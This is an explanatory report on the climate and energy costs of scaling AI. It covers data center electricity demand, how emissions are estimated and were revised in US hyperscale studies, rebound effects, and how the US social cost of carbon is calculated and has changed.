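# The climate and energy costs of scaling AI, and how governments and companies weigh them

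## Why AI growth has costs that its price leaves out

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers that use a lot of electricity. When gas or coal plants supply that electricity, they emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate everywhere, and other pollutants, which mostly harm people who live nearby or downwind. The price of an AI service covers the seller's electricity bill, but in most places that bill includes little or nothing for this harm. New data centers can also require an electric utility to build plants and power lines that its other customers help pay for. The price of AI may leave out benefits too, because AI can help societies cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate.

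### Why better AI has needed more electricity

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer has it predict a huge quantity of text, one word fragment at a time, while an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the errors. Around 2020, developers learned that the errors shrink fairly predictably when they increase parameters, text and computation together, and that useful abilities tend to improve as the predictions do. Scaling AI means using more computing power to train and run it so that it becomes more capable.

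AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as scaling. These algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, but the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have mostly used those savings to build stronger models rather than to cut their power bills.

Computation uses electricity to switch transistors on a chip, which gives off heat, and fans and chillers use more electricity to remove that heat. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for the electricity used to train Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models. For each kilowatt-hour that the AI chips used, the researchers counted another 0.74 for the rest of the computing equipment, then added 20 percent to the total for cooling and the building's other needs. The data center therefore used about 2.1 kilowatt-hours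 for every one used by the chips. The final training runs came to about 1.95 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 190 American homes use in a year. Olmo 3 is small by frontier standards, and frontier developers rarely publish comparable numbers.

Training an AI model is mostly one large job that ends before the model is released, while running it, which engineers call inference, uses electricity every time someone uses the model. A single use takes very little. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites an estimate of about 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and a benchmark of about 0.42 watt-hours for a short question to the later GPT-4o. At that rate, a service that answered a billion short questions a day would use 420 megawatt-hours daily and pass the electricity used to train GPT-3 in just over three days, though GPT-4o almost certainly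 took more electricity to train. Popular models run millions or billions of times a day, and *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026) attributes most of the expected growth in AI's electricity use to inference.

The line between training a model and running it has also become less clear. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the benchmark in *Expert Assessment* put some of them above 33 watt-hours for a long prompt, nearly 80 times as much as the short GPT-4o question. Developers teach this skill partly by having the model generate many attempts and rewarding the correct ones, so part of the training consists of running the model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this last stage of training took 17 times as much electricity in the reasoning version as in the ordinary one, though still only about 6 percent as much as the model's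 basic training.

Meanwhile the electricity needed for any given task has been falling very fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and publishes projections, estimates in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that energy per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year recently. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use now. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Total use keeps rising anyway, because more people use AI and because they use it for heavier work. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a task with many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Cheaper computation is itself part of the reason. John Sterman, who studies complex systems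 at MIT, calls this the direct rebound effect: greater efficiency lowers the cost of AI, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some of the savings, as Walsh explains in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*

### How much electricity is at stake

The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little over 1.5 percent of global demand. That was 17 percent more than the year before, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand and slightly more than its estimate of Japan's total electricity use today. In November its annual World Energy Outlook raised the projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, as Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂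 emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

The November figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That scenario counts policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet their pledges, as Evans (2026) explains in *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. The figure is a conditional projection with a wide range around it. In the highest case of the IEA's 2025 study, data center demand tripled by 2030. The agency now considers the more aggressive near-term cases less likely because equipment is scarce, but sees room for higher demand after 2030.

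Even current figures are partly estimates. There are no public statistics on how much people use AI, and the IEA had to estimate the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from its water use.

AI accounts for only part of data centers' electricity use. Data centers also store files, stream video and run ordinary business software, and many sites do several of these jobs along with AI. The IEA reports that consumption at "AI-focused" data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025, and expects it to triple by 2030. These growth rates give a rough upper limit on AI-focused sites' share of the total. All data centers together added about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025. After growing by 50 percent, a third of what AI-focused sites used that year was new, so even if they accounted for the whole increase, they used about 210 terawatt-hours, a little over two fifths of the total. Their share was smaller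 if other data centers grew too, as they probably did. Tripling from 210 would bring AI-focused sites to about 630 of the 950 terawatt-hours projected for 2030, or two thirds, which is also an upper limit. Neither figure includes AI work in ordinary data centers.

### Costs and benefits outside the price

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not included in its price. Suppose a company runs gas turbines beside its data center. The company pays for the turbines and the gas, and its customers pay for the AI service. A family half a mile away breathes the exhaust, and neither the company nor its customers pay for the family's asthma medicine. That medical cost is an externality, but the gas bill is not, however large it gets, because the company pays it and can pass it on to its customers.

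AI's growth has externalities of several kinds, and they fall on different people:

- Climate damage. Data centers and AI cause only about 0.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy, as Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk estimate in the work that Walsh describes, but the share is growing. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it, and much of that harm falls on people not yet born. Economists value it with the social cost of carbon, the present value, in dollars, of the worldwide damage from one more metric ton.
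- Local air pollution. Fine particles and the gases that form them harm people within reach of the power plant, and the harm comes soon.
- Costs to the electricity system. A data center is a large load, meaning a single customer big enough to change what a utility must build. When the utility spreads the cost of new plants and lines over everyone's bills, households pay for capacity that they did not ask for.
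- Benefits for mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation cuts emissions, and adaptation reduces the harm that a changed climate does. AI can help with both, for instance by finding faults in a power grid before they cause an outage, and people who never bought an AI service may gain.

Sterman would add water use and the demand for critical metals to the list. He and Turliuk want governments to make companies pay the full, system-wide costs of their data centers, which would move much of the third item into the price of AI. The benefits are harder to price because many of them are still forecasts, while the emissions are happening now.

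### Who does the weighing

No single body adds up these costs and benefits. National governments set climate and air pollution rules and also want their own AI industries. US federal agencies have tried to speed up data center permits. The European Commission aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. China's government supports new computing clusters, but senior officials, including the president, have warned against building too many.

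In the United States, state utility regulators decide what an electric company may build and how it divides the cost among its customers, so they have a good deal of power over the third item on the list and less over the first. By late 2025, at least 37 states offered data centers tax incentives, which have the opposite effect of a charge for external costs. Local planners approve or refuse the sites. According to a count cited by the IEA, US projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone, as local opposition grew. AI companies choose where to apply, what kind of power to buy and how much to spend. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025.

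Together, these bodies control where companies build computing capacity and how fast. Location matters because grids differ in the fuel they burn, how many people live downwind and how much spare capacity they have. The same server can cause several times more pollution in one region than in another. Speed matters because a developer can often finish a data center before a utility can finish the power plant and lines to serve it. When that happens, existing plants run harder, and in many places the ones with spare capacity burn gas or coal. Slower growth would give cleaner supply time to catch up, but it would also delay any benefits from AI.

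The two choices also affect each other. If a town refuses a data center, the developer may just build it in another town, where the grid could be dirtier or cleaner, and local planners have little reason to find out which.

### Electricity as a limit on AI growth

Until recently, data center developers could usually order the electricity they needed. A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, but a large AI site can draw more than 100, as much electricity as 100,000 households use. The largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. By 2027, one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 homes.

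Utilities and equipment makers cannot keep up with the growth of AI. In many jurisdictions a new grid connection takes five to ten years. The IEA puts average delivery times at two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and about five years for gas turbines. *Surge in data center investment may overwhelm global grids* (Eastmoney, 2026), from a Chinese finance site, summarizes the World Energy Outlook's warning that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than the present peak demand if companies built them all. The outlook also lists 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. If those sites ran at full capacity all year, which they would not, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025.

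Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, names power grids rather than AI chips as the bottleneck. The IEA's own evidence is more mixed. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which has been so scarce that its makers can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. That is roughly the rate of building in the agency's central projection, so for now chip supply would hold growth to about that pace even if electricity were plentiful. But electricity looks like the more lasting limit, because a memory maker can open a new factory in about two years, while a grid connection can take five times as long.

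Delays in getting electricity constrain AI data centers much more than its price does. An advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the computers. Running a kilowatt all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $880, or around 2 percent of that investment. A company with so much capital tied up loses far more from waiting a year for power than from buying expensive power, so it will pay extra to avoid the wait.

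Some US developers are building gas-fired plants on site, and the IEA thinks such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. But to keep the power reliable, a developer must install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center needs, and the turbines come from manufacturers that are already overbooked.

Energy policy now affects how quickly AI companies can add computing power. Regulators can speed this up by reforming the queue for grid connections, or by letting a data center connect early if it agrees to cut its power use when the grid is strained. Governments can also use the same controls to slow this growth. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has only recently invited applications again, for 200 megawatts. The IEA notes that national policy makers increasingly see data centers as essential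 to security and economic competitiveness. This view gives them a reason to approve power plants quickly, and the plants they can approve fastest may not be the least damaging.

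## How many tons of carbon AI's electricity causes

Data center operators rarely publish how much electricity a site uses, and governments seldom require them to. Researchers therefore estimate the emissions from permits, satellite images, company announcements and records of what each power plant burns. The calculation is simple, and estimates differ mostly because they use different inputs.

### From megawatts to tons

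The calculation starts with the power that the computers can draw, in megawatts, and multiplies it by the 8,760 hours in a year. Computers rarely run at full power, so the next factor is the load factor, which is the average draw as a share of the maximum. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole building's electricity to the computers' electricity, then adds cooling and other overhead. That gives the year's electricity use. Multiplying it by the grid's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide that power plants emit per unit of electricity, turns it into tons:

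emissions = computer power × 8,760 hours × load factor × PUE × carbon intensity

A data center with 100 megawatts of computers, a load factor of 0.6 and a PUE of 1.2 uses about 631,000 megawatt-hours a year. At the US average carbon intensity of about 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.37 tons per megawatt-hour, that causes about 233,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, give intensities of about 7 grams for Sweden and 554 for Poland, so the same data center would cause about 4,400 tons in Sweden and 349,000 in Poland. Better cooling that cut the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would reduce emissions by only about 8 percent.

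Some published capacities cover the whole building, including cooling, while others cover only the computers. Xie and colleagues apply the PUE only to the computer-only figures, which avoids counting cooling twice. For new and planned sites, they also allow for projects that developers never finish and the years an operator takes to fill a building with servers.

### Average and marginal emissions

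The carbon intensity in that example is an average, the grid's total emissions divided by its total output. Marginal emissions, the extra emissions that extra demand causes, can be very different.

Suppose a grid gets 60 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants and wind farms, which emit almost nothing while running, and 40 percent from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grid's average is 160 grams, so the 100-megawatt data center's share comes to about 101,000 tons a year. But the nuclear plants already run at full capacity and the wind farms can't produce more than the wind allows, so the gas plants supply the extra electricity when the data center opens. The grid's emissions therefore rise by 400 grams for each extra kilowatt-hour, or about 252,000 tons a year.

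The marginal figure can also be lower than the average one. On a grid that is half gas and half coal, with coal at 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average is 700 grams and the data center's share is about 442,000 tons. If gas plants supply the extra power, emissions rise by only 252,000 tons.

Average emissions assign each customer a share of a grid's existing pollution. The shares add up to the total, which makes the method suitable for inventories. Marginal emissions measure how much higher emissions are because the data center exists, which is what a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to approve it. Marginal figures do not add up in the same way. If every customer on the first grid took responsibility for 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the total would be two and a half times what the plants emit.

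Marginal emissions, the emissions a data center adds, are hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same grid without the data center. In the first months, existing plants generate more power to meet the new demand. Over ten years, a large load can lead a utility to build a solar farm or a gas plant, or to keep an old coal plant open. Where a government caps the power sector's total emissions, extra demand may add little to them.

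### What the largest US data centers emit

In November 2026 a team led by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici published a study in *Nature Sustainability* of 403 hyperscale data centers in the United States, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use. From May 2024 to April 2025 these sites used about 82 terawatt-hours, or 1.8 percent of US electricity, and caused about 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Dominici (2026) explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that no public list of the sites existed, so the team built one and checked every site against satellite images.

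The team multiplied 403 sites by their average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, including cooling, and by the 8,760 hours in a year. Applying a load factor of 0.58, their central assumption, gives 82 terawatt-hours. The researchers could not observe how hard each site was running, so they also tried load factors from 0.48 to 0.70, which gave 68 to 99 terawatt-hours and 21 to 31 million tons.

The estimate uses average carbon intensity. It places each of the 403 sites in its balancing authority, the area within which one operator keeps supply and demand equal, and assumes that every plant there supplied the site in proportion to the plant's yearly output. On this basis, about 54 percent of the electricity came from fossil fuels, mostly gas. A marginal estimate, which measures how much emissions would change if the sites shut down, would probably be higher. If gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour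 cut their output to match, emissions would fall by about 33 million tons.

The team's earlier figures were much larger. In their first preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues reported more than 52 million tons for the same 403 sites. A revised preprint from June 2026, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, gave about 45 million tons.

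| Version | Load factor | Electricity (TWh) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions (million metric tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint | 0.663 | 94 | about 560 | more than 52 |
| June 2026 preprint | 0.58 | 82 | 545 | 45 |
| *Nature Sustainability*, November 2026 | 0.58 | 82 | about 313 | 25.7 |

Lower carbon intensity accounts for about three quarters of the drop from 52 to 25.7 million tons, and the lower load factor accounts for the rest. The fuel mix suggests that the published intensity is correct. The June preprint attributed 38 percent of the electricity to gas and 15 percent to coal, nearly the same shares as the published study. With gas at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal at about 1,000, that mix gives roughly 305 grams. To reach the preprint's 545 grams, the fossil plants would have had to emit as much per kilowatt-hour as coal plants on average, although they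 burned mostly gas.

This correction also overturns one of the preprints' main findings, that hyperscale data centers use unusually dirty power. The share of their demand on grids dirtier than the national average fell from about 90 percent in the June version to about a quarter in the published study.

News reports have given the published result of 25.7 million metric tons as 28.3 million tons and as 31 million, and both figures are compatible with it. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), written for the Associated Press, gave 28.3 million US short tons, which equal 25.7 million metric tons. Emily Atkin, who writes the climate newsletter Heated, gave 31 million, the top of the range.

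Atkin also called the study almost certainly a massive undercount. The researchers had to leave out 272 possible sites, and she blames lawmakers for letting technology companies disclose so little. The criticism is fair if readers take 25.7 million tons as the total for US data centers. Guidi and colleagues compared their sample with all US hyperscale sites, which they estimated from IEA data to use roughly 120 terawatt-hours. At the published carbon intensity, that much electricity would cause about 38 million tons. The roughly 200 terawatt-hours that all US data centers used in 2024 would cause about 63 million.

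Maji, Hanafy and colleagues estimate in *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads* that all US data centers emitted 65 to 92 million tons in 2024. Their carbon intensities cover the whole life cycle of the fuel and the power plant, which raises the estimate. So 25.7 million tons is probably well under half of the national total, but it could overstate AI's emissions because many of the 403 sites also do ordinary cloud computing.

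### Emissions from making the machines

All of these US figures leave out embodied carbon, the emissions from making servers and buildings. Analysts usually spread a machine's manufacturing emissions over its working life. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), a study that simulates data centers, uses 3,542 kilograms for one type of server with AI chips. A job that occupies such a server for 1% of its working life accounts for about 35 of those kilograms.

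Manufacturing makes up a larger share of a server's emissions when the grid is cleaner. Suppose the server draws 1.5 kilowatts, cooling included, for four years. At 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, its electricity causes about 16.5 tons, and manufacturing makes up 18 percent of the total. At France's 43 grams, the electricity causes 2.3 tons, and manufacturing makes up 61 percent. Replacing servers more often also raises manufacturing's share, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, a review of research on computing's energy use, notes that data centers may replace them every two or three years.

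Manufacturers rarely publish embodied carbon, so researchers often estimate it as a general share of total emissions. *OpenDC-STEAM* assumes 40 percent for a data center. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a review that found about 30 percent for information technology as a whole. Applied to the 403 US sites, these shares would add 11 to 17 million tons to the 25.7 million. The lower end seems more plausible for busy servers on an American grid, and even that may be high, because the 30 percent figure includes phones and laptops, which use little electricity over their lives.

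The choice of what to include can affect an emissions estimate more than any other factor. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects published estimates of global data center emissions for around 2020, which range from 38 to 330 million tons.

### How much of it is AI

Few operators report how much of their electricity goes to AI. Many global estimates start from a proxy, such as the number of AI servers shipped, which indicates roughly how much power AI uses but not which grid supplies it. Dodds's *AI data centers may have created as much pollution as New York* reports a peer-reviewed study that found AI likely causes more carbon dioxide emissions in a year than New York City, which emits roughly 50 million tons.

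Xie and colleagues built their estimate from individual sites. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centers worldwide and found direct evidence of AI use, such as a company's announcement that it had installed AI chips, at only 181. They trained a statistical model on those 181 to recognize other likely AI sites from features such as liquid cooling and densely packed servers. They estimated that AI-oriented sites used 57 terawatt-hours in 2024 and caused 20.4 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions, with 70 percent of those emissions in the United States.

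The method can overestimate or underestimate AI's electricity use. It counts all the electricity at an AI-oriented site, even if some of it runs other services, such as video, and it misses AI work at sites with no public sign of it. The omissions probably matter more. The IEA's growth figures are consistent with up to about 140 terawatt-hours at AI-focused sites in 2024, nearly two and a half times the method's estimate. So 20 million tons looks like a low estimate for AI in 2024, and 50 million is possible.

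### Demand against cleaner grids

Xie and colleagues project that by 2030, AI-oriented sites will use about 250 terawatt-hours of electricity and cause 68.7 million tons of carbon emissions if current climate policies continue. Those emissions would be 3.4 times the 2024 figure. The total would be 48.3 million tons if governments put their grids on a path to net zero emissions by 2050. Under current policies, emissions from these sites would fall in only 6 of the 80 countries and US states the researchers examined.

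Data center demand is growing faster than grids are getting cleaner. Maji and colleagues found that US carbon intensity fell by about 2.2 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while forecasts had data center demand growing by 13 to 27 percent a year. Even at 13 percent, demand would double in six years while carbon intensity fell by about an eighth, so emissions would rise by about 80 percent. Their worst case is a 4.1-fold rise in US emissions from data centers between 2024 and 2030. With slower demand growth and fast decarbonization, emissions would fall by 8 percent, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth in demand.

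On-site gas plants weaken the effect of cleaner grids. Xie and colleagues expect "behind-the-meter" plants, which supply a data center directly instead of through the utility, to provide 20 percent of the electricity at US AI sites by 2030. They calculate that AI sites in Texas would cause about 17 million tons in 2030 if the state's grid stayed as it is. A cleaner grid would cut that to 10 million, but the announced on-site plants would bring it back up to 16 million. Average and marginal emissions are nearly the same for these plants, because any extra electricity comes from the data center's own turbines. Xie and colleagues leave out contracts for clean power elsewhere on the grid, which can lower the emissions a company reports without changing what its local plants burn.

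### Why efficiency gains may not cut electricity use

Between 2010 and 2020, the world's demand for computing grew 9.4-fold, but efficiency gains kept the rise in data centers' electricity use to only 10 percent, according to IEA figures that Maji and colleagues cite. They think those gains are running out because chips are improving more slowly and the best cooling systems already use little extra energy. AI tasks are still becoming much more efficient, but demand has grown even faster.

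Some of that growth is the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose a new chip halves both the electricity and the cost of each calculation. With an elasticity of -0.7, people run about 1.6 times as many calculations. Electricity use falls by 19 percent instead of 50, so rebound cancels about three fifths of the saving. With an elasticity of -1.2, they run 2.3 times as many, and electricity use rises by 15 percent. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

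In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested how efficiency and demand interact up to 2050. They added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy markets, land use and emissions together. The sector's electricity use equals the number of calculations times the energy per calculation. Price and income determine the number of calculations, and the researchers set the energy per calculation themselves.

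If energy per calculation stays fixed, US AI data centers would use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. If efficiency instead doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use would fall to levels that Kim and colleagues call implausibly low, so they treat that case only as a stress test.

Income is the main driver of demand. The central assumption is that demand for AI computing grows by 2.5 percent for every 1 percent growth in income, an income elasticity of 2.5. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increases electricity use around 2050 by about 150 percent. Varying the price elasticity from -0.2 to -1.2 changes electricity use by no more than 5 percent. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that price-based policies alone would have limited effect.

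The price result is limited evidence about rebound because it tests only modest price changes, while rebound comes from large falls in the price of AI. Such a wide range of elasticities can make so little difference only if the price hardly moves, in this case by roughly 10 percent or less. Growth in the fixed-efficiency case is also slow. The number of calculations rises by only about 3.5 percent a year after 2030, whereas electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025. The model has no separate term for new uses of AI, such as agents that work for hours on one task, and it measures efficiency per calculation, which misses algorithms that need fewer calculations.

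AI may also make incomes grow faster. Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management think this indirect rebound matters far more than AI's own electricity use. In *Will AI derail global climate goals?*, they estimate that emissions from AI and data centers would add perhaps 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and find that more efficient AI would barely change that.

The weak response that Kim and colleagues found is plausible for electricity prices, as opposed to the price of AI. A year's electricity costs only about 2 percent as much as building and equipping an AI data center, so a 20 percent rise in the electricity price would raise the total cost over five years by less than 2 percent. With an elasticity of -0.7, demand for computing would fall by a little over 1 percent. A carbon price that raised electricity bills by 20 percent would cut emissions mainly by changing which power plants companies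 build and run.

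## How a ton of carbon is given a price

To weigh carbon emissions against power bills and construction costs, an analyst needs a dollar value for each ton emitted. US policy has usually used the social cost of carbon (SCC), an estimate of the worldwide damage that a ton does. The analyst multiplies the tons that a decision adds or avoids in each year by the SCC for that year. Computing the SCC itself is harder, because it requires projections of the economy, the climate and human health over nearly three centuries.

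The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) is the most thoroughly documented attempt to price a ton of carbon. Its central value for a ton emitted in 2020 is $190 in 2020 dollars, or about $240 in 2026 dollars according to *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*, from Resources for the Future (RFF). RFF, an economics research institute in Washington, isn't a neutral judge of this estimate because its researchers built parts of the EPA's model.

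### From one extra ton to a stream of damages

The EPA runs the calculation as four modules in sequence. The socioeconomic module supplies 10,000 widely varying possible futures for population, income and emissions, each running to 2300. Researchers extended the United Nations' population forecasts and had ten demographers review them. For economic growth, they fitted a statistical model to 118 years of records from 113 countries, and gave more weight to the judgment of ten economists the further ahead they projected. Ten other experts estimated emissions, allowing for climate policies that governments may yet adopt.

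For each future, a simplified climate model called FaIR calculates global temperature twice, once with the projected emissions and once with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in a chosen year, such as 2020. The difference between the two runs is the pulse's effect on the climate. Each future also gets its own values for uncertain quantities, such as how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. FaIR approximates the results of large climate models without simulating the atmosphere in detail, so it is fast enough to run thousands of times. Separate models calculate sea level rise.

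The damage module turns the extra warming into dollars. Economists disagree about how to do this, so the EPA used three versions and averaged the results. The Climate Impact Lab, a consortium of university researchers, estimates damages for nearly 25,000 regions. An RFF model estimates them by country. Howard and Sterner's statistical summary of older studies gives only a worldwide total.

Deaths from heat and cold are the largest item in both detailed models. The Climate Impact Lab collected death records from 40 countries and compared hotter and cooler years in the same place. It also measured how the effect of heat varies with local income and usual climate, and used the result to allow for adaptation such as air conditioning. The EPA then valued each American death at about $10 million in 2020 dollars and scaled that figure by average income elsewhere, so a death in a country with a tenth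 of US income counts as about $1 million. Economists defend this scaling because it reflects what people can pay to reduce their own risk, but it makes the SCC lower than using the American figure for every death would.

For a ton emitted in 2030, with a 2 percent discount rate, the two detailed models give these damages in 2020 dollars:

| Harm | Climate Impact Lab model | RFF model |
|---|---|---|
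| Deaths from heat and cold | $179 | $104 |
| Crops | $4 | $103 |
| Lost working time | $47 | not estimated |
| Energy use | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total reported by the EPA | $233 | $219 |

The Climate Impact Lab items add up to $229, slightly less than the reported total. The summary of older studies gives $238, so all three versions are within a tenth of each other. This agreement provides limited reassurance, because the two detailed models assign different amounts to individual harms. Adding up the higher of the two models' figures for each harm would give about $340, and adding up the lower, with lost working time counted as zero, would give about $106.

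### What a damage a century away is worth today

The discounting module converts each future year's damage to its value in the year of the emission. The present value of $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is $1,000 divided by (1 + the discount rate)^100. That is $226 at a rate of 1.5 percent, $138 at 2 percent and $85 at 2.5 percent. The SCC changes about as much with the rate, since much of the harm from a ton comes that late. For a ton emitted in 2020, the EPA estimates an SCC of $340 at 1.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $120 at 2.5 percent, all in 2020 dollars.

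The EPA doesn't apply one constant rate. It uses a rule that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + elasticity × growth

Pure time preference is how much less people value well-being just because it comes later. Growth is the yearly increase in consumption per person. The elasticity measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With an elasticity of 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. In the EPA's central case, pure time preference is 0.20 percent and the elasticity is 1.24, so growth of 1.5 percent a year gives a discount rate of 0.20 + 1.24 × 1.5, or 2.06 percent.

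Nearly all of that rate comes from the expectation that future people will be richer. If growth stopped for a century, the rate would fall to 0.20 percent, and the $1,000 damage would be worth about $819 today.

Each of the 10,000 futures has its own growth and therefore its own discount rate, which raises the value of distant damages. Suppose growth over the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 2 percent. The $1,000 damage is then worth $239 in the slow-growth future and $71 in the fast one, an average of $155. If growth were certain to be 1.5 percent, the damage would be worth $130. The gap widens with time, so uncertainty about growth has the same effect as using a lower discount rate for more distant damages. Richer futures also tend to have larger damages in dollars, which offsets some of this effect. The EPA accounts for this by calculating the damage and the discount rate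 within the same future.

The EPA set the starting rates by choosing the parameters so that the average rate over the first decade matches the after-inflation return on safe government bonds. That return was about 1.6 to 2.0 percent on ten-year US Treasury bonds between 1991 and 2020, depending on how expected inflation is estimated, and 2.1 to 2.8 percent if the record starts in 1973. Surveys of economists have found a median rate of 2 percent.

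Some philosophers and economists think the rate should come from ethics instead. Ramsey thought it indefensible to count people's well-being for less because they live later. But setting pure time preference to zero would lower the central rate only from 2.06 to 1.86 percent, raising the present value of the $1,000 damage from $130 to $158. Disagreement about how rich future people will be, and how much less a dollar will mean to them, matters more.

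### Why the official US value has ranged from $7 to $190

Federal agencies began using the SCC regularly after 2008, when an appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation for ignoring the value of lower carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero." In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group of agencies. From 2010, the group averaged the results of three older climate-economy models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, at constant discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent.

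In 2017 the first Trump administration disbanded the group. Agencies then counted only damage within U.S. borders and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the value of a ton emitted that year had dropped from $50 to $7 at a 3 percent rate, in 2018 dollars. Both figures use the same discount rate, so the whole drop comes from leaving out damage abroad. A 7 percent rate lowered the value further.

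The Biden administration restored the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, whose *Technical Support Document* (2021) temporarily brought back the earlier values based on worldwide damage, adjusted for inflation. In 2020 dollars, these were $51 a ton at a 3 percent discount rate and $76 at 2.5 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update*. The EPA's $190 estimate followed in 2023.

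The rise from $51 to $190 breaks down roughly into three steps. Cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent raised the old estimate from $51 to $76, a factor of about 1.5. Moving from the old models to the new ones at 2.5 percent raised it to $120, a factor of about 1.6. Cutting the rate to 2 percent raised it to $190, another factor of about 1.6. So roughly two thirds of the rise, in proportional terms, comes from lower discount rates and one third from new models. Part of that third also reflects discounting, because the old rates stayed constant and the new ones fall over time.

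The choice of damage estimates has mattered less so far. With everything else equal, the RFF model's damage estimates give $185 for a ton emitted in 2020, and the much simpler formula in a 2016 version of DICE gives $152, both in 2020 dollars. The DICE figure is lower even though its formula adds 25 percent for harms it doesn't model.

### Other prices for the same ton

Policymakers can also value a ton at the market price of an emissions permit. Under a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions and issues that many permits, which companies buy and sell. The price settles near the cost of the last reduction needed to stay under the cap, so a loose cap produces a low price even if each ton does great harm. California's permits cost a little under $30 a ton in 2025, far below the SCC. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*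 (2024), a law firm's commentary, notes the objection that a market price should follow supply and demand rather than the SCC. But the government decides how many permits to supply, and to decide well it needs some estimate of the damage from a ton.

The British government bases its value for a ton of carbon on its legal commitment to reach net zero emissions by 2050. It estimates the cheapest way to get there and values each ton at the cost of the most expensive ton the country must cut along the way. In 2021 it set this value at £241 (about $310) for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 prices. This method avoids estimating distant harms, such as deaths in 2200, but choosing the target still involves a judgment about damage. A target-based price also falls when clean technology gets cheaper, even though each ton does as much harm as before. The EPA accepts such prices for finding the cheapest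 way to meet a target but not for measuring the benefit of cutting emissions.

An analyst who leaves carbon out of the calculation values it at zero. US federal agencies have mostly done this since 2025, when the White House told them to put a dollar value on greenhouse gases only where a statute requires it (ArentFox Schiff, *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*). Many states still use the social cost of carbon.

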